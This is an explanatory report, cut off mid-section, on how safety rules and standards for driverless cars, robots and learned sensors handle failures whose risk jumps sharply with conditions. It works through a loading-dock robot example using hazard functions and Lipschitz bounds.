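# Safety standards for machine learning systems that can fail suddenly

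## What is a hazard rate, and what makes a failure sudden?

Machine learning systems are computer programs whose behaviour comes from training on data. Some now steer machines that can hurt people, such as driverless cars, drones and warehouse robots. Burton (2022) points out in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that, except for trivial tasks, nobody can write down the correct output for every possible input. Regulators and engineers therefore judge these systems largely by counting failures over a number of miles, hours or trials and comparing the result with a level of risk that society tolerates.

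Some of the statistical methods need the extra assumption that a small change in conditions changes the risk only a little. This is often true. For example, a car that stops reliably from 50 km/h will very probably stop from 51. But a robot driving beside the edge of a loading dock can go from safe to fallen within a few centimetres. A failure is sudden when its probability jumps, or rises very steeply, over a small change in conditions. Nuclear regulators call a closely related idea a "cliff edge effect". "Sudden" here describes how the risk changes with conditions, not how quickly the failure happens. A tyre may burst in milliseconds, but the failure is gradual in this sense if the chance of a burst rises slowly over years of wear.

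### Harm, hazards and rates

Most of the vocabulary comes from ISO and IEC, two international bodies that publish technical standards. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. For example, a robot might carry boxes along a loading dock, a platform about a metre above the yard where trucks back in. The hazard is the drop. ISO/IEC would call it a hazardous situation when the robot works near the edge while a driver stands below, and a hazardous event if the robot falls. The harm would be the driver's broken leg or the wrecked robot. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) gives more everyday examples of hazards, such as a hot surface, a sharp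 edge or a heavy load, which can hurt someone only if that person comes within reach.

Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) counts an unwanted outcome as harm only if it is severe enough, so a scuffed wheel is not a harm. Safety is a matter of degree, and *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) describes the idea that a system is either safe or unsafe as a common misconception. It defines a system as safe when its risk is below the level that society accepts for that use.

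Engineers express the probability part in two ways, and confusing them causes errors. A hazard rate is how often harm or a dangerous failure occurs per unit of time or distance. A failure probability per use is the chance that one attempt goes wrong. *Risk, Failure Probability, and Failure Rate*, a NASA note (Adams, 2017), gives the simplest estimates of both. The rate is the number of failures divided by the total running time, and the probability is the number of failures divided by the number of attempts. In the note's example, land in a "100-year floodplain" floods at a rate of once per hundred years. The probability of at least one flood in ten years is 1 − e^(−10/100), or about 9.5%. This is slightly less than the 10% given by multiplying the yearly rate by ten, because some decades have more than one flood. For rare failures the difference hardly matters, and multiplying the failure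 probability per use by the number of uses per hour gives a good estimate of the hazard rate.

IEC 61508, the main standard for electronic safety systems, uses the term "average frequency of dangerous failures" per hour for what railway engineers sometimes call the hazard rate (Rausand and Lundteigen, *Calculation of PFH*). According to *TPK4120*, a set of university lecture notes (Vatn, 2022), the standard's lowest integrity level allows a continuously working safety function between one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours and one per million hours, and its highest allows between one per 100 million hours and one per billion. Aviation often measures risk per flight instead. The National Academies cite a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights for commercial jets in 2022, which means that a person who flew every day could expect to wait about 25,000 years for a fatal accident.

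### The hazard function

A rate of this kind is one number for a whole pattern of use, so it doesn't show that some conditions are far more dangerous than others. The hazard function, written h(x), is the probability of a dangerous failure given the measured conditions x, which might be speed, rainfall, floor friction or distance from an edge. Reliability engineers already use the same name for a function of time. IEEE's *Hazard Function* defines it as h(t), the failure rate of a component at age t, given that it has survived that long.

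The dock robot has a hazard function simple enough to write out in full. Let its sensor report a clearance d, the distance in centimetres between the outer wheel and the edge. The sensor has some error. Suppose that, given a reading d, the true clearance follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on d, with a standard deviation s of 2 cm. The wheel goes over if the true clearance is below zero, so the probability of a fall on one pass is

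h(d) = Φ(−d/s),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable comes out below z. Every fall is about equally severe, so "risk" can stand for this probability alone.

| Measured clearance | Risk of a fall per pass | Steepness of the curve, per cm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | about 3 in 10 million | 0.0000007 |
| 8 cm | about 3 in 100,000 | 0.00007 |
| 6 cm | 0.13% | 0.002 |
| 4 cm | 2.3% | 0.027 |
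| 2 cm | 16% | 0.12 |
| 0 cm | 50% | 0.20 |

The risk grows about 80,000-fold as the reading drops from 10 cm to 4 cm. At twenty passes an hour, a robot would fall about once in 175,000 hours if it always read 10 cm, and about once every two hours if it always read 4 cm.

*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) uses a similar model for a learned distance measurement, with normally distributed errors and a limit on dangerous failures per hour, following an IEC specification for safety sensors. Structural engineers have also long compared the spread of loads with the spread of strengths and computed the overlap. Adams warns that a safety margin alone is not enough, because it ignores this variation. In the dock example, a reading of 10 cm gives a failure probability of 3 in 10 million if s is 2 cm, but 2.3% if s is 5 cm.

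The formula uses the scatter of true distances around a given reading, but manufacturers usually state the scatter of readings around a given true distance. Treating the two as the same is a simplification. They agree if the robot is about equally often at every clearance within a few centimetres, but differ if it nearly always keeps to one track.

To get from the hazard function back to a single average, weight each condition by how often the system meets it, its exposure p(x), and add up:

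average failure probability = ∫ h(x) p(x) dx.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) base an assessment method on this sum in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*. They divide the space of possible inputs into small cells (a 250 by 250 grid in their worked example), estimate each cell's failure probability and share of use, multiply the two, and add the results across all cells.

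Exposure can matter as much as the curve. Suppose the dock robot reads 10 cm on 99% of its passes and 4 cm on the other 1%. The average is then 0.99 × 0.0000003 + 0.01 × 0.023, or about 1 fall in 4,400 passes, and the close passes account for 99.9% of that. If somebody stacks pallets in the aisle and close passes rise from 1% to 2%, the average doubles, even though the robot, the sensor and h(d) haven't changed. Burton doubts that anyone can fully know p(x) for something as complex as automated driving, and concludes that every measured failure rate only approximates the rate in service.

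### How fast can the risk change?

The assumption of smoothness needs a precise form, and the usual one is the Lipschitz condition, after the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz (1832–1903). In words, a function satisfies it if its value can never change faster than some fixed limit. In symbols, there is a number L such that

|h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for every pair of conditions x and x′,

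where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two. The smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant. For a function with a slope at every point of an unbroken range, it equals the steepest slope, a standard result that Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, restate.

For the dock robot that slope is easy to find. The slope of Φ is the height of the bell curve, which peaks at 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. Dividing d by s stretches the curve sideways and divides the slope by s. The steepest point therefore lies at d = 0, and

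L = 1/(s√(2π)) ≈ 0.2 per cm for s = 2 cm.

So a one-centimetre change in clearance can change the risk by at most about 20 percentage points. Because a single L has to cover the steepest part of the curve, this bound holds everywhere but is of little use at 10 cm, where the actual slope is below one in a million per centimetre.

The constant L grows without limit as s shrinks. It is 2 per cm when s is 0.2 cm and 20 per cm when s is 0.02 cm. In the limit, the curve becomes a step, with certain safety on one side of the edge and a certain fall on the other. No L is then large enough, because two points a distance r apart on either side of the step differ in risk by 1. L would have to be at least 1/r, and r can be arbitrarily small.

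A useful definition of sudden failure has to include both true steps and very steep ramps. Mathematicians distinguish the two, but an engineer whose tests are a centimetre apart cannot. How steep a ramp must be to count as "very steep" depends on the spacing of the tests and on how much risk people will accept. L also has units (0.2 per centimetre is 20 per metre), so nobody can judge whether it is large or small from the number alone.

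### Outcome, margin and probability

People who describe a system as failing suddenly may have any of three quantities in mind, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

A single run ends in either a fall or no fall. If the conditions change continuously from ones where the robot passes to ones where it fails, the result must flip at some point. This happens even in a system that responds very gradually to changing conditions, so a flip from pass to fail in a test record is not evidence of a sudden failure. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on neural networks with controlled sensitivity, makes the same observation about classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. A classifier cannot satisfy a Lipschitz condition unless it gives the same answer to every input, so researchers who call one "Lipschitz" mean the continuous score from which it picks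 its answer.

A margin is a continuous measure of how far the system was from failing. The wheel's clearance is a margin because shifting the robot by 2 mm changes the clearance by 2 mm, even when the outcome flips. Other measures can jump. The depth of the drop under the wheel goes from zero to a metre at the edge, and a car's distance to the nearest pedestrian can go from 40 metres to 5 when a child steps out from behind a van. A classifier's score needs particular care. Varshney notes that distance from the decision boundary means little in regions with few or no training examples, because the boundary there depends more on the model's built-in assumptions than on data.

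The function h(x) describes the probability of failure, which can change gradually even when the outcome changes suddenly. At the dock, this probability rises from 16% to 50% over the last two centimetres.

Whether h jumps depends partly on what x contains. In the formula Zhao and colleagues start from, each input either causes an error or does not, and intermediate probabilities appear only when they pool many inputs into a cell. The dock example works the same way. If x were the true clearance, h would be a step from 1 to 0. It is a ramp because the engineer knows only the reading, and a reading of 4 cm covers some safe passes and some unsafe ones. A claim that the hazard varies smoothly is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the measurements.

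### Where sudden failures come from

According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), robots can do harm because of failures of sensing, control or timing, changes caused by learning, or deliberate attacks. Any of these can build up gradually, but three features of the world and of machines tend to make the resulting harm sudden.

The simplest source of sudden failure is a physical edge. A mug pushed across a table slides safely for most of a metre, then falls when its centre of mass passes the rim. Stairs, kerbs and loading docks have the same kind of edge. Training can't remove this discontinuity because it is part of the environment.

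A switch of mode, in which the system or its surroundings start to follow different rules, is less visible. A ladder leaning against a wall stands still as long as friction at its feet can supply the force needed to hold it. At a slightly flatter angle, the force needed exceeds what friction can supply, and the ladder slides. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes separation, sticking and sliding. Surfaces that are apart exert no force on each other. Surfaces that stick can carry any sideways force up to a limit proportional to how hard they press together, and surfaces that slide are at that limit. These are laws of models. Real contact forces come from atoms repelling and interlocking over tiny distances, but at the size of a robot the change of mode is abrupt for practical purposes.

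A system can switch modes without a jump in its output. *Certified Gradient-Based Contact-Rich Manipulation via Smoothing-Error Reachable Tubes* (2026) simulates a robot pushing an object. While the pusher is not touching the object, changing the command does not move it. Once contact begins, the object moves, so the response curve has a kink at that point. The flat part of the curve is difficult to test because however many measurements a tester takes there, they all show zero response and don't indicate where the flat part ends.

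The remaining source of suddenness is a detection threshold, a sensor reading that triggers an action. A smoke alarm stays silent as smoke builds up, then sounds at full volume when the smoke reaches a set concentration. Many machines have such triggers by design, such as an emergency stop that acts when an obstacle comes within a set distance. Vatn writes that an automatic safety system must act when the dangerous condition arises and stay quiet when it does not. A threshold can fail at either task. Even a false alarm can be dangerous, since a robot that halts for a glint on the floor could be hit by a forklift close behind it.

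Learned systems add thresholds that no engineer chose. A network that labels an image "person" or "no person" turns a continuous score into a choice, and the machine may brake if the score falls on one side of the threshold and drive if it falls on the other. Brau and colleagues report that for many trained networks, a change to the image too small for a human to notice can flip the label. They add that such changes rarely occur by chance. Somebody usually has to search for them, so their existence shows that ordinary inputs can lie very close to the threshold, but it does not give the rate at which a machine in normal use will cross it.

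### What measurement error does to a step

The outcome changes abruptly at the edge of the dock, but the risk changes gradually with the reading. Averaging over random error generally has this smoothing effect. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (2026), a report on physics simulation, notes that a function can be discontinuous while its average over random disturbances is smooth. At the dock, the possible true clearances for a given reading form a bell curve, and the risk is the share of the bell beyond the edge. When the reading is a millimetre closer, a thin slice of the bell crosses the edge. That slice is small when only the tail reaches the edge and largest when the edge runs through the centre, so the risk curve is steepest at d = 0.

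The slope of such a ramp also has an upper limit. *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (2023) studies classifiers whose designers deliberately add noise to the input. It shows that if any function whose values span a range r is averaged over normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the resulting slope is at most r/√(2πσ²). A probability ranges from 0 to 1, so r = 1, and with σ = 2 cm the limit is 0.2 per cm, which is the slope at the dock. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) derives the limit for σ = 1 and shows that a step from 0 to 1 reaches it. The dock's sheer edge is such a step, so the dock robot is the worst case. With the same sensor error, a hazard that sets in more gradually gives a gentler curve.

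A better sensor therefore makes the risk less smooth. Halving s to 1 cm cuts the risk at a reading of 4 cm from 2.3% to about 3 in 100,000, but it also doubles the steepest slope to 0.4 per cm. The robot is safer at every positive reading, yet harder to handle with a method that depends on a small Lipschitz constant.

These figures assume that the sensor's errors follow a bell curve centred on the true value. The figure of 3 in 10 million at 10 cm depends on the curve's shape five standard deviations from its centre, where a few hundred calibration readings will provide no data. The model also leaves out the distance the robot needs to stop. It fails if the sensor misses the edge, perhaps because wet concrete reflects its beam or the bed of a parked truck looks level with the dock, since the reading is then unrelated to the true clearance. If that happens on one pass in 10,000 and the robot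 drives off each time, the average risk over passes that read 10 cm or more is at least about one in 10,000, roughly 350 times the figure from the curve. Requiring a larger reading would not reduce it.

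## Do today's safety rules assume that hazards vary smoothly?

None of the provisions described below limits how fast a hazard may change with conditions or requires manufacturers to assume such a limit. Engineers assume smoothness in the methods they use to comply, mainly when they draw conclusions from the conditions they tested about the ones in between. How far they can rely on such conclusions depends on the evidence a rule requires. This may be a failure rate, results from a set of driving scenarios, a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in stated conditions) or a design feature such as an emergency stop. Most rules combine several of these.

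### The UN regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that writes vehicle rules for dozens of countries, adopted the first global rules for self-driving vehicles. It passed identical requirements under two treaties. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists them as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Under the 1958 treaty, manufacturers can sell a vehicle from one member country in the others without further checks, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 treaty, which has no such mutual recognition. Each 1998 member determines whether it can adopt all or part of the text into national law, and tells the forum why if it cannot, according to *Proposal for a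 New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) put the start date roughly one month after the vote, but François Guichard, secretary of the working party behind the rules, told the news agency AFP to expect January 2027.

The central piece of evidence is a safety case. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, describes it as a set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers must support it with simulation, track tests and road tests, and authorities audit whether the scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. UN News adds that virtual test tools must meet credibility criteria and manufacturers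 must keep monitoring their vehicles in service.

The drafters chose this over a single number or test. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from the law firm Sidley, contrasts the safety case with a "bright-line performance metric". Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March 2026 that the texts relied more on the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* uses the competent driver as a general point of comparison. Manufacturers may apply it in different ways, and the guidance does not treat any one approach as better than the others.

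Whether a safety argument assumes smoothness depends on the evidence the manufacturer chooses. Comparing average crash rates requires no assumption about how the car behaves in similar conditions. But a manufacturer that tests braking at 30 and 50 km/h and concludes that the car is safe at 40 assumes that it brakes similarly at all three speeds. A safety case sets out the manufacturer's reasoning, so an auditor can question this assumption, but only if the manufacturer has written it down.

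The same framework will apply to "end-to-end" systems, in which one trained network turns camera images more or less directly into steering and braking. Japan collected views from governments and industry, and GlobalAutoRegs reports broad agreement that Regulation No. 185 generally suits these systems and that regulators should not treat them as a special case. Respondents also thought it important to be able to explain a system's behaviour and trace the root cause of a failure. Both are harder when the system has crossed a threshold that it learned in training, rather than one that an engineer wrote.

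### The European Union's scenarios and thresholds

The EU's approval rules for driverless vehicles, which date from 2022, are more specific. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers passenger and goods vehicles in a predefined area or on a fixed route, and cars that park themselves. The details here come from the 2022 wording, which the Commission amended in March 2026 through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026).

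Manufacturers have to show that the vehicle is no more dangerous than a manually driven one, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian crossing. A footnote suggests an overall figure of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, but manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. Under the scenario requirement, a shuttle can't make up for being poor at roundabouts by being excellent on straight roads. But risk is still compared overall within each scenario, so a vehicle can pass even if it performs badly in a narrow range of speeds.

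Some of the duties themselves change at a sharp line. When another vehicle cuts in, the automated vehicle must avoid a collision if the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) is above

v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2.

Here v is the closing speed, β is the maximum deceleration, ρ is the delay before braking starts and τ is the time the brakes take to reach full force. For a vehicle whose passengers are seated and belted, the regulation sets β at 6 m/s², ρ at 0.1 s and τ at 0.3 s. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, the three terms are 1.39, 0.10 and 0.15 seconds, so the duty begins at 1.64 seconds. The duty applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in.

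Below that threshold, the vehicle may switch from avoiding the collision to reducing its severity if the manufacturer can show that the switch makes people safer. In town, a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h. If the pedestrian moves faster and the vehicle can no longer avoid the collision, it may change strategy on the same condition. The regulation also requires a vehicle that reaches the limit of its approved operating conditions to bring itself to a safe stop, so it was evidently written with the expectation that vehicles would change mode.

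Even the simple physics behind the cut-in formula is not smooth in the Lipschitz sense. Suppose the closing speed is 60 km/h and the vehicle brakes perfectly, but the other car cuts in δ seconds too late. The impact speed is then about √(2βvδ), where β is the braking deceleration and v is the closing speed. That gives about 5 km/h for a hundredth of a second and 16 km/h for a tenth. Impact speed rises continuously from zero, but its slope is infinite at δ = 0, so no Lipschitz constant exists. This applies to impact speed, which affects severity, but errors in measuring the gap would still smooth out the probability of a collision.

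One documentation requirement comes close to addressing whether risk can change suddenly. Manufacturers must list every variable that the system senses, define its working range and describe how it affects the vehicle's behaviour. A complete description would include any value at which the behaviour switches. Authorities then check the documents by sampling, using track and road tests, simulated faults in individual units and difficult cases, such as an object that is hard to detect or the edge of the approved operating conditions.

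### China and the United States

China published a mandatory national safety standard for autonomous driving systems in August 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that it covers cars, buses and trucks at Levels 3 and 4, but not automated parking. At Level 3, the system drives itself in some conditions and a person must take over when asked. At Level 4, it doesn't need a person to take over within its approved conditions. Manufacturers must run simulation, field and road tests and maintain safety processes throughout the product's life. Level 3 vehicles must also have a monitor that checks whether the driver is ready to take over.

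In January, China's delegate to the UN working party said that China's national rule built on the UN draft and added more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026). More detail could help or hurt with sudden failures. For example, a fixed list of test speeds makes results comparable between companies, but developers can also learn from it which speeds won't be tested.

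The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that NHTSA plans one. The agency will first ask for comments on "behavioral competencies", the things a vehicle must be able to do, with tests to measure them. It aims to finish before President Trump's term ends. Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, wants objective standards that let a manufacturer know "with certainty" whether a vehicle complies.

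The plan followed several incidents. Waymo, the largest US operator of paid driverless rides, recalled thousands of vehicles after some drove through construction zones at speed. Its cars had also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. A competency test would presumably include a construction zone. Mcity, a test centre at the University of Michigan, has already built a competency test for automated vehicles. Of the approaches in this section, a pass/fail test relies most on the assumption that nearby conditions are alike, because one layout of cones represents thousands of others. A regulator could reduce that reliance by choosing the layouts at random, but would lose some of the certainty that Morrison wants to offer.

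### From an accident rate to a test distance

Companies build their safety cases using technical standards, which sit below these laws. ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken, such as when a working camera misidentifies a shadow as an obstacle. It includes a method for calculating how many kilometres of test driving are needed for a given acceptable accident rate. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) sets out that method for automatic emergency braking.

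The engineers first choose the dangerous behaviour, in this case braking for no reason, which could cause a rear-end collision. They then choose a benchmark. In the standard's example, the system must not brake wrongly more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions.

The benchmark's value comes from traffic statistics. Dividing the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions gives the average distance between collisions. To be cautious, engineers use a high estimate of the distance and a low estimate of the collisions. Suppose a country's vehicles cover 700 billion km a year and have 350,000 such collisions, or one per 2 million km. A safety factor of 2 makes the limit one wrongful braking per 4 million km. The standard also allows a correction for collisions in human driving that followed justified braking, which this example leaves out.

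The next step is a statistical model. The standard's example uses the Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that occur at a constant average rate. If the true rate is A per kilometre, the probability of driving τ kilometres without an event is e^(−Aτ). The engineers want a system at the limit, or worse, to pass with a probability of at most α, so they set e^(−Aτ) = α and solve for the distance:

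τ = −ln(α)/A.

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is about 3, so the car must drive 3 × 4 million = 12 million km without braking wrongly once. At 99% confidence, the distance is 18.4 million km. At 67%, the level in the standard's example, it is 4.4 million km. However, a system exactly at the limit would then pass the test one time in three. Betschinske and colleagues note that ISO 21448 requires a safety factor of at least 1 but sets no minimum confidence level.

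A single wrongful braking fails the test. The engineers then have to start again, usually after changing the system, because driving further would give a bad system extra chances to pass by luck. They can plan from the start to allow one wrongful braking, but the required distance then rises from 12 million to 19 million km. Good systems can fail too. A system with half the allowed rate of wrongful braking has only a 22% chance of completing 12 million km without one, and a system with a tenth of the allowed rate has a 74% chance.

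The formula uses neither a distance between conditions nor a Lipschitz constant, so it still holds when the hazard function has a step, provided the test fleet meets the dangerous conditions as often as customers will. Betschinske and colleagues stress that the test must sufficiently cover the relevant scenarios, known and unknown, and that engineers must justify their choice of routes.

### The pressure to drive less

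For rarer and more serious harm, the distances become impractical. For the EU's indicative figure of one death per ten million hours, the same formula gives 30 million hours without a death at 95% confidence. That would take a fleet of 1,000 vehicles about three and a half years of driving day and night. According to Betschinske and colleagues, a draft of ISO/TS 5083, a specification for automated driving, instead suggested that Level 3 systems need about as much real-world test driving as existing driver assistance systems. BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety for automated driving systems. Design, verification and validation* (2025) is the British edition of the published specification.

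ISO 21448 includes ways to shorten the drive. The simplest is to account for the fact that most wrongful braking hurts nobody. If another vehicle is close behind in 10% of cases, its driver fails to react in time in 10% of those, and half of the resulting crashes are severe enough to count, then only 1 wrongful braking in 200 causes harm. The allowed rate of wrongful braking therefore rises 200-fold, and the required distance falls from 12 million km to 60,000 km.

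This calculation works without assuming smoothness, but its probabilities must be right. If the system mostly brakes wrongly in dense traffic, another vehicle may be close behind in 50% of cases, and the distance should be 300,000 km. Betschinske and colleagues cite earlier work pointing out that such probabilities can depend on the system itself, because when a system drives continuously, it influences the situations it gets into.

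Engineers can also shorten testing by using evidence from older products. ISO 21448 allows them to draw on "knowledge from prior vehicle programmes", and they can do this with Bayesian statistics. They state how likely they think each failure rate is before the test, then update those beliefs with the results. If the initial beliefs are favourable, the test needs fewer kilometres. Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small changes to a system's architecture can shift its behaviour significantly, and that no standard method exists for including knowledge from earlier systems in the calculation. Engineers who use this approach assume smoothness across designs instead of across conditions, so they expect similar systems to have similar failure rates. Retraining a neural network can break that assumption even when the hardware stays the same.

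Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten such approaches and found that all had missing steps or other substantial shortcomings, and that none could fully replace road testing. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to combine limited driving with simulation and chosen scenarios, a combination that relies more on assumptions about untested conditions.

### Standards for faults, software and AI in vehicles

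ISO 26262, unlike ISO 21448, covers harm from electronics that malfunction. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often people are exposed to it and how easily a driver could control it. For the most demanding rating, the standard sets a hardware target of less than one dangerous random failure per 100 million hours. Software has no such rate, so engineers instead show that they followed strict design and testing methods.

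Two common software testing methods are directly relevant to sudden failures because they are designed for outputs that jump. In equivalence class testing, engineers sort inputs into groups that the program should treat alike and test one or two from each. In boundary value analysis, they test on both sides of every border between groups. For a program that must stop a robot when an obstacle is within 50 cm, they might test 20 cm and 200 cm with the first method, and 49, 50 and 51 cm with the second. These methods work because engineers know from the specification where the output should jump.

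A trained network does not come with a list of the input values at which its behaviour changes. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* concludes that traditional methods based on equivalence classes and boundary values cannot be applied to learned software, and that developers have to revalidate the whole system after any retraining. An engineer who tests a network at scattered inputs and assumes that it behaves similarly between them is still sampling, but without knowing which inputs to test.

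Two newer documents allow engineers to assume that hazards vary smoothly, but require them to defend that assumption as part of a safety argument. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, extends the approach of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in road vehicles, including the choice of training data and evidence about the trained model. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and lists many topics that the case should address, but sets no pass mark for road tests.

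### Robots and machines

Rules for robots and factory machines put more weight on failure rates and design features. IEC 61508 allows a continuously operating safety function at integrity level 3, the second highest, one dangerous failure every 10 million to 100 million hours. This rate can still be correct if a laser scanner misses a person only when sunlight hits it at one angle, as long as the engineers know how often that happens.

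ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. It requires features such as emergency stops, protective stops and limits on speed or contact force, along with reliable control circuits for them. ISO 3691-4 sets similar requirements for driverless industrial trucks, and ISO 13482 for personal care robots. Many of these features are designed to act at a set threshold. To test a truck's scanner, engineers put a standard object in its path and check that the truck stops in time. Passing this test doesn't establish that the truck will stop in similar conditions, since a kneeling worker in dark overalls may reflect less light than the test object.

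The EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. It also requires that machines with such behaviour not act beyond their defined task and movement space. This second requirement sets a hard boundary, which a manufacturer could enforce with a fence or a controller separate from the learned part.

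The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, which includes some safety components of machines. Developers must manage risks, keep records and test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they set in advance. The Act does not set those thresholds. As passed in 2024, it applied these duties to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying this to 2 August 2028.

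### A learned distance sensor

The clearest case of smoothness entering through a method comes from IEC TS 62998-1, the specification for safety sensors that *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* proposes to apply to a learned distance measurement. It uses the distribution of a sensor's outputs to calculate how often they will be dangerously wrong. The required probability P of a safe output is

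P > 1 − L/D,

where L is the highest allowed number of dangerous failures per hour and D is the number of times per hour that the system relies on the sensor. For integrity level 3, the proposal uses a limit of 2.5 dangerous outputs per 100 million. This fits a limit of one dangerous failure per 10 million hours and four uses an hour.

The engineers then need to know how large an error they must tolerate to reach P. In the proposal's example, the errors follow a normal distribution, so the engineers only need its standard deviation. The dock robot passes the edge 20 times an hour, so at level 3 it may misjudge the edge dangerously on at most 5 passes in a billion. On a normal distribution, the cutoff for errors that rare is 5.73 standard deviations from the centre. If the standard deviation is 2 cm, the robot must keep a measured clearance of 11.5 cm.

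The earlier figure for 10 cm, one fall in about 175,000 hours, meets only the lowest integrity level. Adding another 1.5 cm makes the calculated rate almost 60 times lower, without anyone having to observe a fall or a near fall. Confirming the figure of 5 in a billion with 95% confidence, without assuming a distribution, would take about 600 million passes with no dangerous error. The calculation instead assumes a normal distribution and uses a few hundred calibration readings.

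Assuming that errors are normal with a fixed spread is much stronger than assuming smoothness, because it determines the whole hazard function, including its steepest slope. It also rules out the possibility that the sensor misses the edge altogether. If rain raises the standard deviation from 2 to 2.5 cm, a clearance of 11.5 cm gives about 2 dangerous errors per million passes, some 400 times the limit.

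The formula P > 1 − L/D does not require a bell curve, so an engineer could use a distribution with heavier tails or calculate P separately for dry and wet floors. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* also acknowledges a lack of experience with the method and leaves each industry to discuss whether it suits learned systems.

### Rules, methods and the gaps between tests

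A critic could object that distinguishing a rule from the methods used to comply with it understates how much the rules depend on smoothness. The EU regulation requires authorities to check for "reasonable coverage" of the chosen scenarios, and judging coverage requires some idea of how far a test result extends. If authorities routinely accept tests at 10 km/h intervals, smoothness is part of the rule in practice, whatever its wording.

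The objection is stronger for tests at chosen points and for simulators. The EU regulation requires manufacturers to show that a simulator's results correlate with physical tests. An engineer who compares the two at a few speeds and then relies on the simulator at all the others assumes that its error does not jump in between. The objection is weaker for failure counts from representative driving, and for a barrier that stops the robot whatever the learned software does. The EU regulation therefore allows both evidence that depends on smoothness and evidence that does not. The International Atomic Energy Agency, by contrast, explicitly names cliff edge effects in its requirements for nuclear plants. The UN drafting group has already asked for authority to write amendments, so Regulation No. 185 could still change.

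| Rule and status in late 2026 | Main evidence | Where smoothness could enter |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, adopted June 2026 | Safety case, audits, tests, monitoring in service | Claims about conditions between tests |
| EU 2022/1426, in force, amended 2026 | Overall and per-scenario risk, tests, documents | Choice of test values; use of simulators between physical tests |
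| China's mandatory standard, from July 2027 | Simulation, field and road tests; safety processes; driver monitor at Level 3 | Results at set test conditions standing for others |
| Planned US rule, no text yet | Competency tests | One test layout standing for many |
| ISO 26262 | Hardware failure rates, strict development methods | Sampling a network whose borders nobody knows |
| ISO 21448 | Validation target, scenarios, monitoring | Evidence from similar systems; scenario tests that replace driving |
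| ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 | Safety argument | Any step from tested to untested inputs |
| IEC 61508, with IEC TS 62998-1 for sensors | Dangerous failures per hour | The assumed distribution of errors |
| ISO 10218, ISO 3691-4 and ISO 13482 | Design features, reliable controls, tests | Test objects standing for people |
| EU Machinery Regulation, from January 2027 | Design features; outside assessment of some learned safety components | Tests of the learned component |
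| EU AI Act, high-risk duties for products from August 2027 as passed | Risk management, tests against preset thresholds | The developer's choice of metrics and test data |

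## Do tests that count failures need hazards to vary smoothly?

Tests that count failures do not need the hazard function h(x) to vary smoothly. If the trips in a test are a fair sample of real use, the failure count gives a valid limit on the average failure rate. But the limit applies only to that average, so the real failure rate can exceed it if a dangerous condition that was rare during the test becomes common later.

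### The chance of missing a rare failure

Suppose a warehouse robot usually keeps well away from the loading dock, but one trip in 10,000 takes it past the edge, and half of those trips end in a fall. The probability of a fall on a randomly chosen trip is then

r = 0.0001 × 0.5 = 0.00005,

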